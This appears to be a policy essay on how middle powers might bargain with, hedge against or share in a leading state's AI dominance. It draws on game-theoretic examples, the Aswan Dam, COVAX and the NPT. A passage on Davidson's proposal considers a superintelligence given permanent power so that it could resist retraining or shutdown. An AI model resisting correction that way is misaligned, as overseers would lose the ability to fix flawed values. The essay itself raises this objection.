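If all five suppliers hold out, each gets 8. But a supplier that expects the other four to hold out does better by taking the deal, since it gets the guarantee anyway and avoids the tariffs. One that expects the embargo to collapse also takes the deal. A supplier gains from holding out only when its own decision determines whether the embargo holds. If all five take the deal, each gets 3, and Washington has given up 15 in total to avoid a guarantee worth 50 to the suppliers.

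Requiring all five suppliers to hold out would prevent free-riding, because the coalition would fail if any one of them left. But Washington could then break it by offering a single member slightly more than 8. Leicht worries about this, and asks whether Britain would really refuse large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls.

He suggests that members commit most of their money at the start, with no way to withdraw it. In the example, a member that stood to forfeit a deposit of more than 5 would do better to hold out, whatever the others did. Washington could raise its offer, and the deposit would then have to rise too. The example also leaves out loyalty and reputation, which have helped to hold NATO and the EU together, but those institutions took years to build.

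### What middle powers had agreed by late 2026

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has done the most to promote such a coalition. In January he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to get "at the table" or end up "on the menu". In a passage of the speech quoted by the former British foreign secretary Hague (2026), he called for coalitions formed issue by issue among partners with enough in common, rather than a single bloc.

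The most substantial result came on 30 October, when Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future". Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) lists more than twenty measures and says that Canada will become the EU's first associate member, though what membership will involve is undecided. Scott's *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (2026) found that only three of the technology items had moved beyond proposals. The two sides had negotiated a digital trade agreement, which was not yet in force, and had reached a separate pact between their competition authorities. Canada had also joined Europe's supercomputing programme.

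Only the supercomputing programme adds to anyone's AI capacity. It lets Canadian researchers and businesses join European users of JUPITER, a machine in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Leicht's project would need more than a hundred times as many chips, and newer ones. The joint work on AI infrastructure and cloud services was still at the proposal stage.

Other agreements were mostly declarations. Canada and Norway issued a statement on sovereign technology after their ministers met in February. On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. This may prove useful, but Anthropic, Microsoft and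 OpenAI also signed it, and companies are unlikely to join a coalition against their own lead. Nine days later, Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister was still asking for rules that nobody had agreed on.

Britain has been more cautious. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) also reports that she insisted this should not weaken the relationship with Washington. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that relying on closeness to the United States makes less sense by the day, but British policy had not yet moved that far.

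Canada has suffered some consequences for its approach. President Trump threatened it over its closer ties with the EU, and The Irish Times' *Europe and Canada ‘not fair weather allies’, Carney tells European Parliament* (2026) reports that Carney rejected the threats in September. Canada's conduct comes closer to meeting Brooks and Wohlforth's test than anything else in the year's diplomacy, although trade and defence explain much of the dispute.

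Canada supported a proposal for an American-led alliance at the G7 summit in June, while Fable 5 was still offline, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). It did so when the cut-off should have made it easiest to recruit countries into a coalition against American control. The summit produced nothing binding, but in late June the EU joined the US-led Pax Silica, after France initially objected. Brookings counts 24 signatories and concludes that middle powers fall back on frameworks led by Washington when they have not built their own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes even Canada's strategy as a combination of issue-based coalitions, targeted laws and more AI capacity at home, which a government can start building without waiting for four other countries to stay committed.

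## The case that they would hedge by building their own AI

A country that builds some AI at home does not have to guess which power will win, and it can still buy American products. Governments have hedged against other uncertainties in this way for decades, most visibly in Southeast Asia, where many trade with China and train with the American navy without siding with either country.

### Why hedging is more than indecision

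In *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, the Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik defines hedging as insurance for states that face high stakes and great uncertainty. A hedging state keeps ties with several partners, avoids taking sides, and pursues policies that counteract each other, so that if one goes wrong another limits the damage.

Vietnam's policy towards China fits this description. In 2020 it accused the Chinese coast guard of sinking a fishing boat and welcomed an American aircraft carrier. But its ruling Communist Party holds regular exchanges with China's, and its 2019 defence white paper rules out military alliances and foreign bases. An undecided government would have put off both the carrier visit and the party meetings. Vietnam went ahead with both despite the drawbacks, and each relationship gives it some protection if the other fails.

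In the Asan Forum's *Hedging in Post-Pandemic Asia*, Kuik defends hedging against the charge of opportunism, calling it "the avoidance of speculation" because the state declines to bet on any one power. The reply is fair, but the definition could cover almost any mixed foreign policy. A stricter test is whether a government pays for something it would need only if its main partner let it down.

Kuik observes that hedgers rarely admit to hedging, because announcing it signals distrust of the partner. By that standard, ministers who advertise "sovereign AI" are hedging badly. Kuik also sees no room for small states to hedge once the great powers are at war, and *The variable effectiveness of hedging strategies* (Ciorciari, 2019) points out that governments sometimes cannot get adequate protection, whatever they offer in return.

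### The Aswan High Dam

The best-known hedgers of the Cold War were the non-aligned countries, including Egypt, India and Yugoslavia, which stayed out of both blocs and took help from each. India got steel mills from the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain in the same decade. Egypt's attempt to finance a dam shows both how well hedging could work and how it could fail.

President Gamal Abdel Nasser wanted a high dam on the Nile at Aswan to irrigate new farmland and increase Egypt's electricity supply eightfold. It would take 15 years and cost $1.3 billion, including more than $400 million in foreign currency. Nasser also wanted arms, and when the United States hesitated to sell them, he bought them in September 1955 from Czechoslovakia, which was acting for the Soviet Union. The World Bank had been considering the dam for two years, but Time's *Egypt Granite Wall* reported that the United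 States began to act only after the Soviet Union offered $300 million for it.

*The Suez Crisis and the American Presidential Election of 1956* (Klingaman, 1977) says that in December 1955 the United States and Britain offered Egypt a $70 million grant to start building the Aswan High Dam and, subject to legislative approval, a $130 million loan for later stages. The World Bank would lend another $200 million. In return, Egypt had to concentrate its own resources on the dam, award contracts competitively, limit its foreign borrowing and agree with Sudan on sharing the Nile's water. The Water Diplomat's *From development aid to geopolitical leverage* (2026), which summarises research by Asit Biswas and Cecilia Tortajada, says Egypt saw these terms as infringing its sovereignty.

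Nasser asked for better terms. President Eisenhower concluded in February 1956 that Nasser was offering Egypt's allegiance to the highest bidder, and the Eisenhower administration never replied. Congress also disliked the project, and an American attempt to broker peace between Egypt and Israel had just failed. In a memorandum attached to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, July 11, 1956* (1956), the British admitted that a main purpose of the offer had been to keep the Czech arms deal from being repeated, and that this had not worked.

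By July nobody in Washington knew what Moscow was offering. Some reports described an interest-free loan of $400 million, repayable in cotton over sixty years, while a British report said there was no firm offer. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State*, Allen speculated that Nasser's bargaining position would be "severely deflated" if he visited Moscow without a Western commitment. Allen proposed telling Egypt privately that the United States could not proceed for the moment, while holding out hope of future help, but someone wrote "Not approved" on the document.

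Nasser then said he would accept the original Western terms. On 19 July Secretary of State John Foster Dulles withdrew the offer, and Britain followed within days. On 26 July Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company, saying its revenues would pay for the dam. Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn.

The Soviet replacement took more than two years. *An Egyptian-Soviet Agreement about the Aswan Dam Construction (1959)*, which the two governments signed in December 1958, provided up to 400 million rubles (about $100 million at the ruble's official gold value) for the first stage, at 2.5% interest over 12 years. Egypt had to cover any overrun with exports, and Soviet organisations took charge of technical management. Construction began in 1960, and the Soviet Union then offered to join the second stage on the same terms.

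Egypt got its dam, and competition between the superpowers had helped to produce the Western offer. But a country can play two patrons against each other only while both can supply what it wants and both still want its loyalty. Once the United States withdrew, Egypt had only one foreign lender to negotiate with, and it got a loan instead of the grant the West had offered for the opening work. Eisenhower's reaction also suggests that a country can lose a patron by hedging too openly.

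If one state dominated AI, hedging countries would be worse off than Egypt was in 1955, unless Chinese suppliers stayed close enough to American ones to make Washington compete. Otherwise, a country that wanted an alternative would have to build it itself.

### Choosing which layers to control

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four ways a middle power can gain more control over its AI. The country can specialise in something the AI supply chain needs, align with a superpower, pool resources with other countries, or hedge by combining foreign and domestic systems.

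A country can specialise or hedge largely on its own, whereas alignment requires a willing patron and pooling requires committed partners. Specialising can bring great leverage, as it has for the Netherlands, but a government has to guess which part of the supply chain will matter and then keep hold of it. Chatham House counts Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for the UK.

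Chatham House thinks hedging best suits countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have the expertise and face no immediate threat to their existence. Japan rents American computing power and buys access to American models, but it also invests in Japanese-language models for government services. Making such a mixture work is expensive because engineers have to connect systems that competing companies designed separately. Proprietary data formats can still tie a customer to one supplier. A country that buys from American, Chinese and European suppliers may also find that all three distrust it.

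A hedging country has to decide which layers of AI to control. Suppose a hospital in Osaka uses AI to read scans. Its doctors use an application that sends each scan to a model. The model runs on chips in a data centre, which needs a steady supply of energy. Developers would use data from the hospital's own records to adapt the system to its patients.

A foreign government can interrupt some of these layers much faster than others. It can cut off a model hosted abroad overnight, as Washington did in June. Chips already installed keep working, so an export ban does its damage over several years. A domestic data centre offers less protection if an American company owns it, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that US-headquartered companies store abroad. Energy and data are the layers that most governments already have some control over.

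Brookings therefore recommends "modular sovereignty", keeping alternatives at the layers that matter most and accepting dependence elsewhere. Countries would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and telecommunications, where American platforms are less established and regulators may reject a Chinese controller at any price. Competing on price would fail, since China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024. Where a foreign open-weight model is cheap and secure to adapt, Brookings would have countries use it to save money. It also wants them to share the largest costs, which again raises the problem of holding a coalition together, but a single government could choose its layers in the same way.

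### Four national programmes

South Korea, Japan, France and the UK have all partly hedged by funding their own AI. Their headline sums mix public and private money and cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which country is trying hardest.

| Country | Money | Compute | Models | Main foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About $75 billion announced in June 2025 | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips promised in October 2025 | Eight notable models in 2025 and four more in the first half of 2026 | Nvidia processors |
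| Japan (Noetra) | Investment from 44 companies and organisations | About 27,500 Nvidia chips planned | First major model due around fiscal 2028 | Nvidia processors, American cloud services |
| France (mainly Mistral) | €109 billion announced in February 2025, mostly private and partly from the Gulf | 18,000 Nvidia systems announced for a first phase | Mistral's general-purpose models, some with open weights | Nvidia processors, Microsoft financing and customers |
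| UK | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | About 5,400 Nvidia chips in the Isambard-AI supercomputer | No national general-purpose model | American models, chips and cloud services |

South Korea has made the most progress so far. According to Chatham House, its lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. The country is far from that goal, but it has some bargaining power because Nvidia needs its memory chips. Brookings considers South Korea's models impressive given the resources behind them, but not as good as the best American and Chinese systems.

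Japan's effort is narrower and slower. Noetra plans a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal 2028 and one for robots around fiscal 2030. By then, American developers will probably have replaced their current models several times. Noetra's advantage is the operating data inside Japanese factories. Competing manufacturers could contribute this data without exposing their secrets, because developers can train a shared model on it without moving it out of each plant.

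Mistral still develops models, but it has expanded into hosting other companies' models and selling computing capacity. That may be sensible business, and a European host is useful insurance, but it gives France less independence in the models themselves than a national champion is supposed to provide.

The British government expects to build only part of what it needs at home. Its plan distinguishes computing power that the state owns or allocates, private capacity located in the UK, and capacity abroad through partners. Liu (2026) writes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that the Sovereign AI Unit works like a venture capital firm. It has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that began as a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet. Such investments may help British industry, but they would do little to replace an American model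 that stopped working.

### What a hedge can fail to cover

All four programmes run on Nvidia chips, so Washington could stop them from expanding. They are better protected against what happened in June, because a domestic model on chips already installed would have kept running. But a long embargo on chips would leave domestic models further behind every year. Brookings suggests stockpiling processors, designing domestic chips for running models, and supporting manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus, but concedes that none of this would close the gap at the frontier.

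Finding customers may be harder than finding chips. Most businesses will buy the better American model while they can, and a fallback that nobody uses earns no revenue and attracts few engineers. Governments could become customers themselves, since public authorities in the EU spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Brookings proposes that they reserve a binding share of selected purchases. This is a mild form of the protection that Leicht fears would leave a country's firms with worse tools. The harm should be tolerable if the rule covers only power grids and defence, but it would grow quickly if governments extended the rule to ordinary businesses.

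The spending is also scattered. Brookings estimates that a credible effort in industrial AI alone would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than any of these governments has committed. The EU's public money for gigafactories has shrunk since early 2025, and the first should open only around mid-2028. Gaia-X, an earlier European cloud project, spent years on standards and pilots without producing a competitor to the American companies. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, also finds that many national projects worldwide lack clear funding or technical expertise.

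Washington may object even to a modest hedge. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell governments that signing the Pax Silica declaration was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint project among middle powers. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter.

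### Options and bargaining power

Supporters of hedging answer that most of these criticisms assume the wrong goal. Less than two weeks after the June order, Ito (2026) argued in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* that countries should learn to evaluate many models and switch between them, because a cut-off does much less harm to a customer who can go elsewhere. Ito co-founded the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which would presumably gain from such a policy.

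The argument holds if a single company raises its prices or shuts down. It is weaker if the US government restricts American models, as it did in June with both Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest ones. The hedge therefore needs at least one system outside American control, even if that system is noticeably worse.

Suppose access to the best American models is worth 100 a year to a country, and its own fallback system would be worth 70. Without the fallback, Washington could demand concessions worth up to 100 a year before the country would be better off refusing. Having the fallback lowers that limit to 30. It could therefore save the country up to 70 a year in concessions even if it is never used, so it might be a good purchase at a cost of 20 or 30.

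If progress then raised the value of American access to 300 but that of the fallback to only 90, Washington could demand up to 210, or 70% of what access would be worth. The fallback would still help, but Washington would have regained most of the bargaining power.

Building a fallback AI is also harder to justify for poorer countries, many of which would first have to build power stations and data centres and train a technical workforce. They might do better with a guaranteed share of the leader's AI, provided they could hold the leader to the guarantee.

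## The case that they would accept a share of the benefits, and whether the promise could bind

A country that could never afford a frontier model loses nothing by promising not to build one. If the leader offered Kenya or Bolivia cheap AI for its schools and clinics in return for such a promise, either government would struggle to explain a refusal to its voters. Much of the Global South is in this position, which is the simplest reason to expect that many countries would accept a share of the benefits.

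The leader could also afford to be generous. If the United States produced 99% of world output, as Davidson thinks possible, 1% of American output would roughly double everyone else's income. But countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea would give up real leverage in exchange for their share, so they would want to know whether the leader would keep paying once it no longer needed them.

### What the proposals offer, and in return for what

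In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries and build military superiority. The coalition would meanwhile offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support for its efforts to promote democracy. Its isolated adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same bargain.

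The benefits could be very large. In what Amodei calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate it would take closer to ten, since $2,000 a person becomes about $12,400 in a decade. He says this would not happen by default. Once the adversaries had given up, the coalition would also have lost a main reason to share benefits in exchange for other countries' support.

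*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a more detailed exchange. Member states would all regulate frontier AI at home and keep chips and cloud computing from non-members that might undercut the rules. To compensate countries for accepting the restrictions, the members that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Recipients would help write the terms and could choose among subsidised models, computing capacity to run them, technical help, training and cash.

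O'Keefe's main sanction is expulsion, which would cut a member off from frontier hardware and software. That would deter Brazil much more than the United States, whose companies design the chips. O'Keefe hopes members would adopt procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the most powerful among them, but those procedures would need some means of enforcement.

A company could also make the promise. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever pass a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. That is now more than $1 trillion a year, several times what any company has earned in a year. A firm's obligation would rise with its profits, up to half of each additional dollar. Signing costs little only while such profits seem unlikely, so O'Keefe and colleagues regard the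 project as urgent.

OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, when it capped investors' returns, at a hundred times their money for the earliest ones, and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) noted reports that OpenAI planned to abandon this model to attract investors. In October 2025 the company replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares, and the non-profit got about a quarter of the company. That stake is still worth a great deal of money, but OpenAI rewrote the promise as the company was becoming valuable enough for the cap to matter.

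Dennis and colleagues also consider whether poor countries need any special arrangement, given that companies already sell AI almost everywhere and prices keep falling. They found that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, and that about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access. Lower prices also don't help people who have no electricity. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, therefore combines redistribution, technology transfer and non-proliferation, and sets out what recipient countries need to have in place first.

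Middle powers would probably ask for more than subsidies. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. He thinks the United States may have to share power if it wants another state to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme. He adds that a country expecting payment for restraint has a reason to speed up its AI programme first.

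### What a recipient keeps if the sharing stops

The proposals use "benefits" for things that differ greatly in how easily the leader can take them back.

| What the leader shares | Typical form | What the recipient has if sharing stops |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Subsidised use of a model hosted abroad | Trained staff and adapted software, but no model |
| Compute | Cloud credits, or chips in a local data centre | Nothing from the credits; chips that work for some years |
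| Money | Cash transfers or dividends | Whatever it has saved, bought or built |
| Control | A veto over major decisions, or a copy of the model's weights | A veto only if someone can enforce it; a copy that still runs but grows outdated |

Access to its AI models is the safest benefit for the leader to share. Justen says Washington could share older models, restrict them to narrow uses such as healthcare, slow them down, monitor every request and keep the ability to switch them off. Each restriction makes the leader more willing to share but leaves the recipient less secure.

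O'Keefe wants benefits to be "robust to their defection", meaning that a recipient should not be able to leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights. But this raises the same difficulty, because a leader that can withdraw benefits from a country that cheats can also withdraw them from one that has kept its word.

Losing a benefit can also leave a country worse off than if it had never accepted it. Suppose Ghana closes its old tax-processing offices because an American model does the work better. If Washington then cuts off the model, Ghana has neither system. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could use such dependence to demand policies the recipient would otherwise refuse.

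Money avoids some of these problems. A government can spend it on AI from another supplier, or on roads and power stations that remain after the payments end. But money can't buy a model that the leader refuses to sell, so a country worried about cyberattacks might prefer a less generous deal that included the model.

### Why a sincere promise might not last

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained that two states may understand each other perfectly and both prefer a bargain to a fight, yet be unable to agree because one of them would later gain by breaking the bargain and nobody could stop it from doing so. This commitment problem is especially severe when power is shifting, because a state that is about to become much stronger can promise anything now and demand new terms later.

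Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Czechoslovakia gave up its German-speaking borderlands, including most of its fortifications, and Britain and France promised to help guarantee the rest of the country. German troops entered Prague less than six months later. A country that supplied the leader with irreplaceable chipmaking equipment in return for promised AI access would face a milder form of this risk, since its own exports would help make the promise unenforceable.

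Suppose the leader promises other countries benefits worth 15 units a year in return for their cooperation. Once the leader is dominant, the most they could force it to provide is 2, perhaps because it still needs some of their minerals. Breaking the promise would then save it 13 a year, so it will keep the promise only if it would lose at least 13 by breaking it. If it would lose 8, say in trade and seized assets, other countries should believe a promise of at most 10. In general, the largest credible promise is the amount they could still extract plus the amount the leader would lose by breaking it.

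Suppose that cooperating costs the other countries 12 a year and is worth 20 to the leader. Any payment between 12 and 20 would leave both sides better off, but nobody should believe a promise of more than 10, so they make no deal. The leader loses from this too, so it has its own reason to look for ways to bind itself. It should look early, because the amount other countries could extract and the amount the leader would forfeit would both probably shrink as its lead grew. If those amounts fell to 1 and 3, the largest credible promise would fall to 4.

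This reasoning assumes an entirely selfish leader, and real governments are somewhat more generous. Still, Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. The United States gave about 0.24%, and it closed its main aid agency in 2025. If the United States produced 99% of world output, though, giving even 0.24% of its income would raise everyone else's by almost a quarter. Even a stingy leader might therefore keep a promise of modest prosperity, because doing so would take such a small share of its income. Keeping a promise to let other countries remain powerful would require it to give up some of its power as well.

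Concern for its reputation might also restrain the leader, since a state that cheats one partner will find it harder to recruit others. Fearon illustrates the limit of this argument with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings can't protect either man, however long they expect to be neighbours, because a dead man can't retaliate. Reputation should therefore be a much stronger restraint on a leader that still needs partners than on one with a decisive strategic advantage.

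### Devices that raise the cost of breaking it

Payment in advance solves the problem only for what the leader has already handed over. Most of the wealth would arrive after the leader became dominant, so it would have to make advance payments from its current budget, and it cannot hand over a model that nobody has trained yet. It would also worry that recipients might take the money and stop cooperating.

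The two sides could instead exchange concessions in small steps. Justen suggests, for example, that China might halt its frontier programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. This works as long as the injured side can still respond to a violation in a way that matters to the leader. A government that expects to lose that ability at a later step may refuse the earlier ones.

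Data centres on foreign soil would give other countries something to seize if the leader broke its promise. Davidson expects AI companies to like the arrangement, because it would strengthen them against their own government. But a host that seized a data centre might get only the chips. The operator could delete the models remotely, and would certainly stop sending new ones. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, supports building data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to ensure that the hosts do not overtake America in compute. A leader that follows this advice limits what it could lose by breaking its promise.

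Equity stakes are easier to arrange, and Davidson imagines middle powers investing billions or even trillions in AI companies in return for guarantees of access. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Washington could not easily make those shares worthless without ruining American pension funds too. It could single out foreign owners, though, much as Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Shares give their holders a claim on profits but very little control, and O'Keefe and colleagues would make the recipients' shares non-voting. Even a friendly company can't honour an access guarantee if its government forbids the export.

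Treaties have a similar weakness. Justen proposes formal treaties with penalties agreed in advance, and perhaps assets held by a neutral party that a state would lose if it cheated. That would help as long as the leader valued the assets more than what it could gain by cheating. But no court can make the United States stay in a treaty. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, as the treaty allowed.

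Contracts with companies look safer because domestic courts can enforce them, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a firm earning a windfall would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might find loopholes or bribe and threaten judges. One of their remedies is to give the recipients any AI that would help the firm in court, though a firm willing to threaten judges would presumably be willing to withhold the AI.

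American companies with foreign customers would have their own reasons to oppose a cut-off, which is why Davidson favours wide adoption. Washington's quick reversal in June 2026 fits this theory, but the order it reversed had also shut out American customers, so it is weak evidence of how hard companies would fight to keep foreign customers alone. Their motive would weaken as the American economy outgrew the rest of the world's, and if 99% of output were American, foreign sales would be a very small share of their revenue.

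### Switches that could destroy the data centres

Davidson has a harsher measure in mind for later, once governments understand how much is at stake. Allies that supply chips would gain the means to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew their access. Davidson credits the idea of these "kill switches" to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A related suggestion is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in orbit. In the example above, a leader that would lose 50 by breaking its promise could credibly promise 15, or much more.

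Washington would have to let its allies hold switches that could destroy data centres across the United States and damage its economy, and then refrain from building spare data centres that the switches did not reach. The allies would also have to be willing to use the switches. Doing so would be an act of war, and a prime minister might reasonably decide to put up with a worse AI model instead.

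The switches would also reward whichever side moved first. The leader would want to disable them before anyone pressed them, and an ally that suspected this would want to press them while they still worked. Fearon gives an exact condition for this instability. No peaceful division will hold by itself if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured as fractions of what is at stake. That advantage is the leader's chance of winning if it strikes first minus its chance of winning if the other side does.

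Suppose the leader would win with probability 0.9 by disabling the switches first, and with probability 0.4 if the allies used them first, a difference of 0.5. If each side would lose 0.2 by fighting, their combined loss of 0.4 is smaller than that difference, so at least one side would always do better by attacking. Kill switches would therefore be safest if neither side could gain much by surprise, which is hard to arrange for a device meant to destroy suddenly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that pre-emptive war is a significant risk before anyone has built the most advanced systems.

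### A superintelligence that would refuse

If middle powers could see the United States heading for total dominance anyway, Davidson proposes that they first demand a pause in AI development. Washington might refuse, and a pause would end eventually, so in the second stage of his plan they would also demand that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. The AI could still help America outgrow everyone else. Citizens of other states would fall far behind Americans in wealth and power but still become rich by today's standards. In a more ambitious version, the AI would also make sure that middle powers kept equal access to frontier models.

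This device is supposed to make the leader unable to break its promise, whereas the others punish it for doing so. Davidson thinks the United States might agree because it would give up little that it wants. It could still grow rich and protect itself. In exchange for giving up the option of conquest, it would gain economic cooperation, and other states would have less reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

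Davidson acknowledges that the promise would be hard to make binding. A future American government might retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one without the restriction, change the law or bomb the data centres it runs on. For the restriction to survive all of these, the United States would have to hand political and military power to the AI permanently, which Davidson says might seem insane to Americans. Handing over that power would also go against the common safety precaution of keeping models correctable in case training has given them flawed values. An AI that could resist every attempt to remove one restriction could also resist attempts to correct those flaws.

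Verification may be even harder. Even if inspectors found nothing wrong with how a company trained the AI, they would also need to know whether people, helped by other AIs, could later overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He expects that in practice the leader would hand over control gradually, with no clear point after which people could no longer take it back. An ally would then never know exactly when it was safe to give up its remaining leverage.

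Middle powers could make smaller demands now. Davidson suggests that they ask the United States to publish the specifications governing how powerful AIs in its government behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law. These measures would not bind a determined leader, but they would make some preparations for breaking the promise easier to notice.

### What happened when countries promised to share vaccines

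COVID-19 vaccines are a recent test of whether countries share a scarce technology when their own citizens want it too. In April 2020 the World Health Organization and two international vaccine bodies, Gavi and CEPI, launched COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines for countries at every level of income. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

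Many rich governments supported COVAX and also made their own deals with manufacturers. By mid-November 2020, high-income countries with 14% of the world's population had claimed just over half of all reserved doses. Britain began its vaccination campaign on 8 December. COVAX's first shipment, 600,000 doses for Ghana, arrived on 24 February 2021.

A month later, India restricted vaccine exports as infections surged at home. COVAX had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which did not resume deliveries to it until late November. In September, COVAX cut its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion doses. It delivered its billionth dose on 15 January 2022, so it had reached less than half of its target by the deadline. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies.

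The total was an achievement, but supplies were shortest when people needed them most. Many donated doses also came too late to be useful. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million of them, mostly because they were close to expiry. Rich allies could be denied doses too. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia.

COVAX is an imperfect comparison, because the poorer countries had given up nothing in return for the doses and could not retaliate. A country that supplies chipmaking equipment might get better treatment. But withholding vaccines gave rich countries no lasting power over the others, so they had less reason to break their promises than a state with AI dominance would.

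A developer can copy a model almost for free, which makes AI easier to share than vaccines, but running the copies takes chips. If chips were scarce, the leader would have to choose between its own users and foreign ones, as governments did with vaccines in 2021. It could probably keep a promise to share last year's models, because few people at home would still want them, but a promise to share the newest model on release day is much harder to believe.

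## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows about trading restraint for benefits

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a closer precedent than COVAX, because most of its members gave up the right to build a weapon and a few powerful members promised them benefits. It has 191 parties by the UN's count. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Scholars disagree about how much the promised benefits helped keep the number low.

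### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

The United States at first tried to keep its nuclear knowledge secret, even from Britain. In December 1953 President Eisenhower changed course. His speech, later known as "Atoms for Peace", proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity. American research reactors and training programmes followed. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), which summarises work by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, describes how both superpowers abandoned secrecy to share technology with their allies, then together created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to put safeguards on such help.

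Countries that received nuclear aid promised to use it peacefully, but most remained free to build weapons by other means. China, which had received Soviet help, tested a bomb in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated a general treaty, mostly in Geneva, with governments that had no nuclear weapons and wanted something in return for not acquiring them.

Those governments asked for a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the production of bomb material, and a binding promise that nuclear states would not attack them with nuclear weapons. The treaty included none of these. In June 1968 the UN Security Council welcomed the intention of some nuclear states to help a member that suffered nuclear aggression or threats, but five of its 15 members abstained. The non-nuclear governments had more success with the provisions on peaceful technology, much of whose wording Mexico proposed,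 and with the treaty's duration. The treaty would run for 25 years, and then its members would decide whether to extend it.

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office, contains these main obligations:

| Article | Obligation | Means of checking or enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states give nuclear weapons to nobody and help no non-nuclear state to make them | None in the treaty |
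| II | All other members neither make nor acquire them | IAEA inspections |
| III | Non-nuclear members put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards | The IAEA can report violations to the Security Council |
| IV | Every member may use nuclear energy peacefully, and those able to help others must cooperate | None; no amount, price or deadline |
| VI | All members negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming | None; no deadline |
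| X | A member may leave if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests | Three months' notice, with reasons |

The treaty's promises of restraint are specific and inspectors can check them, while the benefits it promises are vague. Article IX limits nuclear-weapon status to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

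### A fair exchange or a cartel

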